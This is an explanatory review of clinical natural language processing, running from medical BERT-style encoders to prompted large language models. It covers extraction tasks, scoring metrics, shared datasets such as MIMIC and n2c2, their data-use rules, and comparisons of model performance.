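# From medical encoders to large language models in clinical settings: tasks, fine-tuning and risks to patient data

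## Clinical notes, the tasks set on them and how models are scored

Clinical natural language processing uses software to turn health staff's notes about patients, such as discharge summaries, progress notes and radiology reports, into data that a computer can search and count. From about 2019 to 2022, most of this software relied on small language models that researchers had pretrained on medical text and then trained again separately for each task. General large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have since taken over much of the work. They sometimes need only a written instruction, though developers often still fine-tune them on labelled notes first. The change also affects patients' privacy, because many of these models run on an outside company's computers and a model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data.

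### What makes a note hard to read

A hospital's record system has structured fields for diagnoses, allergies and prescriptions, which software can read directly, but these fields leave a lot out. Dandala, Joopudi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extraction of Information Related to Drug Safety Surveillance* that entries for drug side effects are often incomplete. The clinical notes contain the fuller account.

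Clinicians write those notes quickly, for colleagues who share their shorthand. *A survey of large language models for healthcare* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "MI", which may stand for mitral insufficiency (a leaking heart valve) or myocardial infarction (a heart attack). Prescriptions often leave out verbs and prepositions. In "itraconazole 100mg qd", an example from *Adverse drug events and medication relation extraction in electronic health records* (Christopoulou, Tran and colleagues, 2019), only the word order links the drug to its strength and to "qd", meaning once a day.

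Negation is common in clinical notes because much of a doctor's job is ruling things out. In *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), radiologists labelled each observation in a set of chest X-ray reports as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. About a fifth of the observations in the training reports were labelled definitely absent, as were nearly a third in one of the two test sets. A keyword search for "effusion" would also count the patients found not to have one.

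Clinical notes can include findings about people other than the patient, such as "Mother had breast cancer at 52." Family history is difficult enough to extract that n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges), a series of public contests in processing clinical text, made it a task in 2019, according to n2c2's *Data Sets*.

Clinical notes also contain a lot of copied text, because record systems let staff start from a template or carry text forward from an earlier note. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system. It counted a word as duplicated if it fell in a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2%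 for those written in 2020. The method catches only exact copies, so the true figure is probably higher, although this health system has many trainees and may not be typical. Copying can mislead software by making one observation look like several and a mistake look well supported. AI documentation tools may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted notes in a network of emergency departments, but it did not check whether those notes were accurate.

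### One sentence, three tasks

A family doctor might write, "Stopped lisinopril because of cough; started losartan 50 mg daily." Both drugs lower blood pressure, and a dry cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril.

Concept extraction, also called named entity recognition, means marking the spans of text that name something of interest and giving each a type. The example sentence has five: two drugs (lisinopril and losartan), an adverse drug event (cough), a strength (50 mg) and a frequency (daily). The types follow the scheme of n2c2's 2018 contest on medication, which used the World Health Organization's definition of an adverse drug event, "an injury resulting from medical intervention related to a drug". The reason for prescribing losartan, presumably high blood pressure, would also be a concept if it were in the sentence.

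Relation extraction means deciding which concepts are related and how. There are three relations here: lisinopril caused the cough, and "50 mg" and "daily" both describe losartan. A common method is to list every possible pair and decide whether each is related. Christopoulou and colleagues did this for the 2018 contest, where the types of the two concepts determine the type of relation (a strength and a drug can only have a strength relation). Pairing each of the two drugs with each of the three other concepts gives six pairs. The last column below shows the answers of an imaginary system that makes one mistake.

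| Pair | Correct answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| cough, lisinopril | linked | not linked |
| cough, losartan | not linked | linked |
| 50 mg, lisinopril | not linked | not linked |
| 50 mg, losartan | linked | linked |
| daily, lisinopril | not linked | not linked |
| daily, losartan | linked | linked |

Document classification labels the whole note rather than spans within it. A suitable label would be "contains an adverse drug event", though in practice the labels are often billing codes. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, a study of primary-care records in which a change of medication points to a side effect, covered all three tasks. Its classifier first detected whether a note contained an adverse event, and further models then extracted the drug, the symptom and the link between them.

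### How the scores work

Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. The system in the table proposed three links and two were correct, so its precision is 2/3. It found two of the three true links, so its recall is also 2/3, and its F1 is 0.67.

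A system that found the cause of the cough but attached "daily" to the wrong drug would also score 0.67, even though its error is less serious. A doctor who trusted the first system might stop a drug that suits the patient and restart the one that caused the cough.

This error is easy to make. "Cough" is fewer words away from losartan than from lisinopril, so a rule that links everything to the nearest drug would produce exactly the answers in the table. Christopoulou and colleagues report that the top team in the 2018 contest raised its F1 from 0.940 to 0.963 by linking leftover attributes to the nearest drug. Their own models, which worked within single sentences, missed about 10% of the links between drugs and side effects, the worst rate for any type. These links made up about 3% of the relations in the development data, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. Treatment durations were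 even rarer and were rarely a problem, because a duration nearly always belongs to the closest drug. Side effects don't follow this pattern, and a note may have no word that states the causal link, as in "Allergies: Bactrim (rash)".

Averaging scores across relation types can hide poor performance on rare ones. A micro average pools all the answers before computing F1, so common types affect it most. A macro average computes F1 for each type and then takes the mean, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Suppose 3% of relations are side-effect links, as in the 2018 data, and a system links every side effect to the wrong drug but makes no errors on the other seven types. Its F1 on side effects is zero, but its macro F1 is 0.875 and its micro F1 is 0.97. Many studies report only the micro average.

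Scores also depend on the matching rule. Strict matching counts a concept as correct only if its type and both boundaries match the annotator's, while relaxed matching accepts an overlap. If a system gets four of five concepts right but marks "50" where the annotator marked "50 mg", it scores 0.80 under strict matching and 1.00 under relaxed matching. Scores from studies that use different rules are therefore not comparable, even on the same notes.

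Relation extraction can be scored with the concepts supplied or end to end, where the system must first find the concepts itself. The 2018 contest did both. The F1 of Christopoulou and colleagues' system fell from 0.947 with the annotators' concepts to 0.877 end to end. Most of the loss was in recall, which dropped from 0.948 to 0.832, because a system that overlooks "cough" can't link it to anything. The end-to-end figure is closer to what a hospital would get.

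Document classifiers usually give each note a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a note counts as positive. AUROC measures how well the scores rank the notes, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive note scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If two notes that mention a side effect score 0.9 and 0.4, and two notes that don't mention one score 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

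A classifier can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms when the condition is rare. If 10 notes in 1,000 describe a side effect, a classifier that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest could easily have an AUROC above 0.9. Yet only 9 of the roughly 59 notes it flags would describe a side effect.

### Encoders and generative models

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict words across a large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, developers give it labelled examples of a task, for instance a few hundred notes with every drug marked, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers come close to the labels. In prompting, the user writes an instruction with a few worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot), and the parameters don't change. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2024), in *Clinical Insights*, describe a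 general move from fine-tuning towards prompting.

Encoders such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words, process a whole passage at once, so the words on both sides of each word shape how the model represents it. The encoder produces a set of numbers for every token, which a doctor can't use, so developers add a classifier on top. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the classifier labels every token as the beginning of a concept, the inside of one, or neither. In the invented sentence, "50" would begin a strength, "mg" would continue it, and "because" would be neither. A separate classifier then judges the candidate pairs. Each classifier works only for the labels it was trained on, so a new task requires new annotation and another round of training.

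Generative models such as GPT and Llama work from left to right and write their answer one token at a time. The prompt contains the task, as in Peng and colleagues' "Extract all medical problems from the following clinical note", and the same model can extract relations when given a different question. But while an encoder with a token classifier can only label words that are in the note, a generative model can write "dry cough" where the note has "cough", or name a drug that appears nowhere in it. Evaluators therefore have to trace each answer back to a place in the note before they can apply strict matching.

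Generative models also tend to be much bigger. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters and Llama 3.1 has 8 billion. Peng and colleagues call both kinds large language models, but the term now mostly means generative models with billions of parameters.

### The notes that most studies share

Real notes contain a lot of protected health information (PHI), which the US privacy law HIPAA defines, roughly, as health information that someone could link to a particular person. Names, dates and record numbers are the obvious identifiers, and hospitals normally remove them, following HIPAA's rules, before releasing notes for research.

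Few hospitals release clinical notes, so many studies use the same collections. The largest is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which holds de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the current one, which covers emergency and intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2019. Its notes comprise 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports, according to PhysioNet, which distributes them.

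MIMIC's notes don't have concepts or relations marked, so researchers who need these annotations use RadGraph and the contest datasets, called i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) in earlier years and n2c2 from 2018. The counts below come from Peng and colleagues.

| Dataset | Text | Notes | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2010 | Discharge summaries, progress notes | 871 | 45,009 | not counted |
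| n2c2 2018 | Discharge summaries | 505 | 83,869 | 59,810 |
| n2c2 2022 | Social history sections | 1,877 | 21,114 | 7,307 |
| RadGraph | Chest X-ray reports | 600 | 17,345 | 12,898 |

These collections are small and overlap in origin. The 2018 notes come from MIMIC-III, and 550 of RadGraph's 600 reports come from MIMIC's chest X-ray collection. Both MIMIC sources draw on records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which also contributed to the 2010 set. Much of what the field knows about extraction is therefore based on the writing of one hospital's staff.

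RadGraph allows a partial check of how well models transfer between hospitals, since its other 50 reports come from Stanford. Jain and colleagues' best model scored a micro F1 of 0.82 on relations in the Boston test reports and 0.73 in the Stanford ones. The radiologists' benchmark fell further, from 0.947 to 0.745, because the two annotators disagreed more about the Stanford reports. The model was therefore close to the human level on those reports, and a good part of its drop probably reflects unclear labels.

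The 2018 set has a different bias, because its organisers picked discharge summaries whose billing codes mentioned an adverse drug event, and 78.2% of the training notes contain one. *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models* reports a share of 12.2% in a collection of children's outpatient notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A system with a good F1 on the contest notes would likely raise a larger share of false alarms in a clinic like that.

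Anyone who wants to use MIMIC must take a course in research on human subjects and sign a data use agreement, and students must also name a supervisor as referee. Each person must apply individually, because PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* rules out sharing the data, even within a team or a class. According to PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026), the site has blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from some of its datasets since July 2025, to comply with a US Justice Department rule, and in June 2026 it warned new applicants of long delays. The contest data are covered by a separate contract, Partners HealthCare's *Data Use and Confidentiality Agreement*. Academic users must state a specific purpose and destroy their copies afterwards, and they may not try to identify patients or build the notes into a product.

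These terms are hard to meet with commercial language models, which mostly run on their makers' servers. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) forbids sharing the data with third parties and strongly recommends models that researchers run on their own machines. It allows an outside service only if the service does not retain the data, train on it or let employees view it. This is one reason many studies of clinical text use open models such as Llama.

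New collections appear slowly because each one needs a hospital's consent, an ethics board's approval, thorough removal of PHI and expert annotation. Three board-certified radiologists, each with at least eight years' experience, annotated RadGraph, and four physician-assistant students and three nurses annotated the 2018 contest's notes. Even a finished collection may not be available to other researchers. In 2016 the contest organisers prepared 1,000 psychiatric intake notes, which they will not release for any other research because of limits set by the ethics board.

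## Encoders trained on medical text, 2019–2022

Most clinical extraction systems of these years started from BERT, an encoder that Google researchers introduced in October 2018. They had trained it on Wikipedia and a collection of books, where phrases like "itraconazole 100mg qd" are rare. Some research groups therefore trained BERT further on medical text, while others trained a new model of the same design from scratch. The groups disagreed about which text to use and whether the general training was worth keeping, but all used much the same training task, predicting hidden words.

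### Masked-word training

The exercise needs no annotators, because the text itself supplies the right answers. In *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the software splits a passage into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 and picks 15% of the passage's tokens at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a placeholder, replaces 10% with a random token and leaves the last 10% unchanged. In a passage of 200 tokens, it picks 30, of which 24 become placeholders, 3 are replaced at random and 3 stay the same. The model then has to predict the original token at all 30 positions. The mixture softens the change between pretraining and fine-tuning, because placeholders never appear in the text used for fine-tuning.

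Suppose the placeholder hides "cough" in the sentence from the previous section, "Stopped lisinopril because of cough; started losartan 50 mg daily." The model computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

The loss at this position is −log p(cough). With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if the model gave "cough" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The loss for the passage is the average over the set M of picked positions:

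L = −(1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} log p(x_i | x̃)

Here x_i is the original token at position i and x̃ is the altered passage. After each batch of passages, training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower L. Because x̃ includes the words on both sides of the gap, the model can use both "stopped lisinopril" and "started losartan", which together suggest that the patient switched drugs because of a side effect.

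BERT's second training task was predicting whether one passage follows another in the source text. Devlin and colleagues trained two sizes of the model, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, on 3.3 billion words.

### Research papers or hospital notes

*BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) took BERT's trained parameters and continued pretraining them on abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The final version took 23 days to train on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

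BioBERT's best-known results are gains of 0.62 F1 points in concept extraction and 2.80 in relation extraction over the best earlier systems, many of them built for a single dataset. General BERT scored 2.01 points below those systems on concepts, so BioBERT beat BERT by about 2.6 points. Its gain over BERT on relations was less consistent. The final version scored 2.7 points higher than BERT on links between chemicals and proteins and 0.5 higher on one set of gene–disease links, but almost 5 points lower on another gene–disease set, which had only 355 relations.

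Only one of the nine concept datasets, i2b2 2010, consisted of clinical notes. BioBERT raised F1 on it from 84.1 to 86.7, so training on research papers helped with hospital text too.

In April 2019, two groups published models trained on notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care collection, and both named their models ClinicalBERT. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained models on about 2 million notes, starting from BERT and BioBERT. Their scores on i2b2 2010, under strict matching, roughly indicate how much each kind of training text helped.

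| Training text | F1 on i2b2 2010 |
|---|---|
| General text only (BERT) | 83.5 |
| General text, then papers (BioBERT) | 86.5 |
| General text, then notes | 86.4 |
| General text, then papers, then notes | 87.2 |
| General text, then papers, then discharge summaries only | 87.8 |

Training on clinical notes improved BERT's score as much as training on biomedical papers, although the notes contained only about half a billion words and the papers several billion. Training on both added about another point on this dataset. It added nothing on a similar dataset from 2012, where BioBERT and the combined model both scored 78.9.

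Some of the test notes may also have been in the pretraining text, because two of the five tasks used notes from MIMIC, and Alsentzer and colleagues did not filter them out. They considered the effect negligible because the overlapping notes were such a small share of the collection. Any overlap would have exposed the model to the notes' text but not to the annotators' labels.

Training on clinical notes made BERT worse at finding patients' names and other identifiers. On a 2006 test of this task, BERT scored 93.9 and the version trained on notes scored 91.5. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute the drop to the way the MIMIC training notes were de-identified. Those notes have a marker wherever a name was removed, while the test notes have realistic invented names, so the model rarely saw realistic names when it trained on MIMIC.

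*ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019) describes the other model of that name and reports how well it and BERT guessed hidden words, a task used to train both. On held-out MIMIC notes, BERT guessed 49.5% of the words correctly and ClinicalBERT 85.7%. This is a far bigger difference than the three or four points that medical training usually added in extraction. Part of it is probably due to templates and copied text, which make hidden words easy to guess without medical knowledge. Fine-tuning also lets general BERT catch up, since the labelled examples are themselves clinical notes. When Huang and colleagues used the models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the AUROC rose only from 0.692 with BERT to 0.714 with ClinicalBERT.

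### One drug name in four pieces

BioBERT and both ClinicalBERTs kept BERT's vocabulary, which Google had derived from general text. The software splits any word missing from the vocabulary into pieces that are in it. For example, naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, becomes "na", "lo", "xon" and "e".

None of these pieces has a medical meaning, so the model has to use some of its capacity to put the word back together. Splitting the word also weakens the training exercise. If the placeholder hides "xon" and leaves "na", "lo" and "e" in view, the model can fill the gap from spelling alone, without learning when doctors give naloxone. A split word also takes up more of the 512 tokens that BERT can process at a time.

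Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, trained a model called PubMedBERT from scratch on PubMed abstracts alone, always masking whole words. Its vocabulary also came from those abstracts and includes naloxone as a single token. On a dataset of drug interactions, the new vocabulary cut the average input from 106 tokens to 76.

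PubMedBERT's developers tested it on BLURB, their own collection of 13 datasets covering six kinds of task. BERT averaged 76.1, BioBERT 80.3 and PubMedBERT 81.2. RoBERTa, a general model trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, averaged 76.5, so adding general text helped much less than training on medical text.

It is harder to tell how much of PubMedBERT's lead came from its vocabulary. Gu and colleagues also trained a similar version that started from BERT's parameters and kept BERT's vocabulary. It scored 80.0, 1.2 points below PubMedBERT, but over three quarters of that difference comes from one dataset, BioASQ, whose test set has 140 yes-or-no questions. On the three relation extraction datasets, the difference averages 0.6 points. Another version used the PubMed vocabulary but trained on general text first, and it also scored 80.0, slightly below BioBERT. The new vocabulary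 therefore seems to have helped mainly when the model trained on PubMed text from the start, and the benefit for relation extraction was small.

BLURB also contains no clinical notes. Gu and colleagues left them out because notes differ so much from research papers, and their results support that decision. ClinicalBERT, which is BioBERT with extra training on clinical notes, scored 77.3 on BLURB, three points below BioBERT. The extra training had made it worse at processing papers. PubMedBERT's lead on papers is therefore weak evidence of how well it would process a discharge summary.

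Researchers working in other languages still face the same choice. *The Word and the Way* (2026) compares three medical models for German. The first continues training a general German model, the second is trained from scratch with that model's vocabulary, and the third is trained from scratch with a new medical vocabulary. The last two differ only in vocabulary, so comparing them tests its effect more cleanly than any comparison in Gu and colleagues' study.

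### GatorTron

The models described so far were all the size of the smaller BERT, and the largest public source of notes was MIMIC. For *A large language model for electronic health records*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), working at the University of Florida with the chipmaker NVIDIA, collected 290 million notes on 2.5 million patients from the university's health system, written between 2011 and 2021. The de-identified notes contained more than 82 billion words, roughly 160 times as many as MIMIC-III. The team added PubMed, Wikipedia and MIMIC-III, built a new vocabulary and trained three encoders from scratch, called GatorTron. The largest has 8.9 billion parameters and took about six days to train on 992 GPUs.

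On i2b2 2010, ClinicalBERT had an F1 of 0.878, the smallest GatorTron 0.889 and the largest 0.900. Scores for extracting relations from the 2018 contest notes differed less, from 0.954 for ClinicalBERT to 0.963 for the largest GatorTron. Yang and colleagues also trained the smallest model on a random quarter of the text, and it did nearly as well as when trained on all of it (0.886 against 0.889 on i2b2 2010, and 0.959 against 0.960 on relations). On these two tasks, therefore, more text and larger models brought only small gains.

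Model size helped more on a harder task, deciding whether one statement about a patient follows from another. Accuracy rose from 82.7% for ClinicalBERT to 86.7% for the smallest GatorTron and 90.2% for the largest. The bigger models were also better with long phrases. GatorTron marked all of "a mildly dilated ascending aorta" as a problem, while ClinicalBERT marked only "mildly dilated" and left out the body part.

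Yang and colleagues did not include general BERT in their comparison, so they give no figure for a gain over it. The models' developers measured the other gains in the table, each on a different test, so readers can't use the last column to rank the models.

| Model | Started from | Medical text | Parameters | Reported gain over general BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | BERT | 4.5 billion words of abstracts | 110 million | 2.6 F1 points, concepts in nine datasets |
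| ClinicalBERT (Alsentzer and colleagues) | BioBERT | About 2 million notes | 110 million | 3.7 F1 points, concepts in i2b2 2010 |
| ClinicalBERT (Huang and colleagues) | BERT | About 2.1 million notes | 110 million | 36 points in accuracy on hidden words |
| PubMedBERT | Nothing | 3.1 billion words of abstracts | 110 million | 5 points on BLURB |
| GatorTron | Nothing | Over 82 billion words of notes, 6 billion of papers | 345 million to 8.9 billion | None reported |

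Outsiders cannot access the Florida notes used to train GatorTron, but anyone can download the model. This is one reason researchers later asked whether such models can reveal text from their training data.

### From concepts to relations

Developers who used an encoder for relation extraction usually found the concepts, paired them up, then marked one pair at a time in the text and classified it.

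The first step is the token labelling described in the previous section, and its classifier can be very simple. Before BERT, developers added elaborate networks on top of their word representations to keep neighbouring labels consistent. Gu and colleagues found that with PubMedBERT a single linear layer worked as well as these networks, and that dropping the distinction between the beginning and the inside of a concept changed F1 by at most about 0.2 points.

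The second step produces n(n − 1)/2 unordered pairs for a note with n concepts, so 40 concepts give 780 pairs. Knowing the concept types reduces this number, because every relation in the 2018 contest joins a drug to a non-drug concept. If 10 of the 40 concepts are drugs, 10 × 30 = 300 pairs remain.

The problem is worse in real discharge summaries, which average about 166 concepts each in the 2018 contest. Going by the counts in *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*, about 53 of these are drug mentions. Pairing each drug mention with each of the other concepts gives about 6,000 possible pairs per summary, of which the annotators linked about 118, or 2%.

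With so few true links, a classifier that labeled every pair "unrelated" would be right 98% of the time but miss every link. Training also favors this behavior, since unrelated pairs make up nearly all of the average loss. Even a classifier that caught every true link and wrongly accepted only 2% of the unrelated pairs would produce about as many false links as true ones, for an F1 of 0.67. Developers therefore used rules to discard unlikely pairs before classification, as Yang and colleagues did.

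The third step, marking the pair, is needed because one sentence can contain several pairs. In the lisinopril sentence, the classifier has to output "linked" for cough and lisinopril and "not linked" for cough and losartan, which it cannot do if it receives the same unmarked sentence both times. Developers either put markers around the two concepts or replaced them with their types, as in "Stopped DRUG because of SIDE EFFECT; started losartan 50 mg daily."

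Gu and colleagues tested both methods on drug interactions, using PubMedBERT and a classifier that works from one summary of the whole passage. The F1 was 37.0 on unmarked text, 82.4 with the names replaced and 82.2 with markers. They then let the classifier use the representations of the two names directly, which tells it which pair is in question without any marks. Unmarked text now scored 79.4, so most of the benefit of marking comes from pointing out the pair. The remaining two or three points may come from discouraging memorization, since a model that can read the names may learn that lisinopril goes with cough and wrongly link the two in a note where a cold caused the cough.

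In the last step, the classifier gives each possible relation a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula BERT uses for hidden words. Fine-tuning lowers the same kind of loss, with the annotator's label in place of the hidden word. Yang and colleagues' classifier used five representations for each pair of concepts, one for the whole input and one for each of the four markers around the concepts.

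### Links across sentences and errors passed on

A doctor may list lisinopril among the medications at the top of a note and mention the cough it caused several sentences later. Many research datasets avoid this difficulty. For the chemical–protein set in BLURB, Gu and colleagues followed earlier studies and counted only links within a sentence. A clinical system that did the same, or that discarded distant pairs, would miss some side effects. Christopoulou and colleagues built a separate model for pairs in different sentences, alongside their single-sentence models. Yang and colleagues gave their classifier the two sentences that contained the concepts, however far apart they were. This keeps the input short but leaves out the text between them, such as a statement that the patient had already stopped the drug.

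Concepts missed in the first step can't be linked later. If a system finds 90% of the drugs and 90% of the side effects, and misses them independently, only 81% of the true pairs reach the classifier. The recall of Christopoulou and colleagues' system fell when it had to find the concepts itself, and the size of the drop is consistent with missing about 6% of the concepts at each end of a link.

Giving a concept the wrong type can also cause errors in identifying relations. Suppose a note reads "Cough on lisinopril, gave dextromethorphan." The cough is a side effect of the first drug and the reason for the second. A labeller that allows one type per word can mark the cough as only one of these, and the rules for forming pairs then lose or mislabel the other relation. Dandala and colleagues tried to reduce such errors with a joint model, which learns to find concepts and relations together,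 so that evidence about a relation can influence the choice of type.

### The 2018 contest on drugs and side effects

The 2018 n2c2 contest became the usual test of this pipeline. Its organisers asked whether software could find links between drugs and adverse events in clinical notes, and split 505 annotated discharge summaries into 303 for training and 202 for testing. *An ensemble of neural models for nested adverse drug events* lists nine types of concept: drug, strength, dosage, duration, form, frequency, route, reason and adverse drug event.

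Teams could enter three tasks: finding concepts, linking concepts that the organisers supplied, and doing both end to end. n2c2 released the test notes in stages so that nobody could use the supplied concepts in the end-to-end task. Teams received the plain notes on September 10 and had to submit their concepts and end-to-end relations by the end of September 12. The organisers released the correct concepts the next morning, for the linking task only. Each team could submit three sets of answers per task and had to stop developing its system once it downloaded the test data.

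The best F1 was 0.963 when systems were given the concepts and about 0.89 when they had to find the concepts themselves. BERT appeared a month after the contest closed, so the entrants used older designs. Christopoulou and colleagues, for example, found concepts with recurrent networks, which process the words of a sentence in order.

Four years later, GatorTron's best relation score on these notes was also 0.963. This looks much more like a score for all relation types together than a score for links between drugs and side effects, which is how Yang and colleagues describe it. Those links are the hardest, yet even BioBERT and ClinicalBERT reach 0.95 in the same comparison. If the description is right, the score is a big advance; if not, the largest medical encoder of its time only matched the contest winner, which had relied on a handwritten rule about the nearest drug. Either way, there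 was little room left for improvement when the concepts were supplied, so progress had to come from finding them.

The overall scores also don't show how rare adverse events are, even in notes that the organisers selected for side effects. Only 5.3% of the drug mentions in the training notes have an adverse event attached. Li, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Extraction of Information Related to Adverse Drug Events*, built an end-to-end system and tested it on MADE, another annotated collection of notes. Links between drugs and side effects were the hardest type to extract, with an F1 of 45.5%. At that level, drug-safety staff would have to check every reported link by hand and would still miss many.

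### The cost of a new task or a new hospital

Fine-tuning took little computing time. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in a few hours on one GPU, and Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT for relation extraction in under an hour. The harder part was obtaining the labelled notes that every new task required. Each task also needed its own copy of the encoder, because fine-tuning changes all of the encoder's parameters. When concepts overlapped in the text, Yang and colleagues trained several models for a single task, one for each type of concept.

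Using a model at another hospital could mean repeating some of this work, even for the same task. Alsentzer and colleagues list their reliance on one hospital's intensive-care notes as a limitation, and Huang and colleagues advise hospitals to retrain ClinicalBERT on their own notes before using it. Following that advice would be demanding, since Alsentzer and colleagues needed 17 to 18 days on a single GPU to train their models. They thought even this might be too much for some institutions, so they released the trained models.

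Retraining the encoder also does not correct for labels that reflect another hospital's patients. In the Vanderbilt children's notes, 14.9% of the mentions of two antidepressants are associated with a side effect, nearly three times the rate for drug mentions in the contest notes. A classifier that learned the lower rate from the contest data would probably miss too many real side effects in the Vanderbilt notes.

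The clinical notes used to train ClinicalBERT and GatorTron all come from the United States. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (2026) applies both models to health records from South Asia, fine-tuning them on local notes and checking the results across sites. GatorTron is also still used for relation extraction, though it now has generative competitors. *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes it alongside Llama 3.1 to work out the order of events in a patient's history.

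## Prompting general models, 2022–2026

In 2022, researchers began testing whether prompting a general model could replace the labelled notes that encoders needed for every new task. Prompted models soon matched human experts on medical exam questions, but for years they trailed much smaller fine-tuned encoders at marking and linking concepts. Most studies that found the opposite gave the encoder little training data.

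### Turning text back into data

To extract information by prompting, a developer gives a generative model a clinical note and an instruction, and the model answers in free text. Given "Stopped lisinopril because of cough; started losartan 50 mg daily" and a request for drugs and side effects, a model might write "The patient now takes losartan and had a cough from lisinopril." A doctor can read this sentence, but a program has to convert it into concepts and links before a database can store it.

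Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, call this program a resolver. For a note x, the prompt is p(x), the model f replies with f(p(x)), and the resolver R returns the final answer, R(x, f(p(x))). R receives the note as well as the reply so that it can match a paraphrase to the note's own words. In their example, the note reads "switched Advil for Tylenol", the model replies "Tylenol and Advil", and the resolver returns a list of two drugs.

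A model can phrase one answer in many ways, so the resolver, the code that extracts the answer from its reply, can take a lot of programming. Agrawal and colleagues reduced this work by putting a worked example in the prompt, in the format they wanted. One of their tasks was to find what a pronoun refers to. When they only asked the question, the model sometimes paraphrased the note or replied that the sentence was unclear, and the resolver ran to 50 lines of code. With a worked example and a reply that already began "'This' refers to", the resolver needed only one line, which removed a quotation mark. Precision was 0.78 when the example's answer was wrong and 0.77 when it was right, so the model seems to have taken little from the example besides the format.

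For relations, the prompt specified one line per drug, with its dosage, route, frequency, duration and reason. The model writes only the links it predicts, which avoids the encoder's long list of candidate pairs. But a plain-text reply contains no scores for the pairs the model left out, so a drug-safety team that wanted to catch more side effects and would accept more false alarms would have no threshold to lower.

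### GPT-3 and the missing labels

Agrawal and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Because the models ran on OpenAI's servers, the team could not use the MIMIC or i2b2 notes. They instead used a public collection of de-identified snippets from four Minnesota hospitals, originally annotated for abbreviations. Two team members labelled 105 snippets for each of three new tasks. The team kept the abbreviations as a fourth task and used research abstracts for a fifth, which was to list the treatments compared in a clinical trial.

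| Task | Measure | GPT-3 | Comparison | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding abbreviations | Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.71 | Model pretrained on MIMIC notes |
| Listing a trial's treatments | Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.35 | PubMedBERT, 4,800 labelled abstracts |
| Resolving pronouns | Precision | 0.77 | 0.60 | Model trained on non-medical text |
| Listing drugs | Recall | 0.90 | 0.73 | Off-the-shelf biomedical software |
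| Drug active or stopped | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.86 | Language model tuned on 20 snippets |
| Linking dosages to drugs | F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | PubMedBERT, 10 labelled notes |
| Linking reasons to drugs | F1 | 0.34 | 0.19 | PubMedBERT, 10 labelled notes |
| Linking durations to drugs | F1 | 0.16 | 0.21 | PubMedBERT, 10 labelled notes |

Several of the comparison systems were weak. Always choosing an abbreviation's most common meaning would have scored 0.79, higher than the first system in the table. For relations, the team fine-tuned PubMedBERT on 10 notes containing 154 drug mentions and tested it on notes from other hospitals, whereas entrants in the 2018 contest had 303 training notes. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could beat an encoder fine-tuned with almost no labels, a common situation in hospitals, but not how it would have compared with a properly trained encoder.

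On the trial abstracts, whether GPT-3 or PubMedBERT did better depended on the measure. GPT-3 listed the right treatments for 17 of 20 abstracts, far more than PubMedBERT. When the team scored the same task word by word, PubMedBERT led with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.61. GPT-3 often included a dosing schedule that the annotators had left out, or gave only an acronym where they had also marked the full name. In the medication notes, it wrote "X weeks" where the annotators had marked "for X weeks". Such differences rarely matter to a doctor, but strict matching counts them as errors. Annotation rules that run to several pages are also hard to fit into a prompt.

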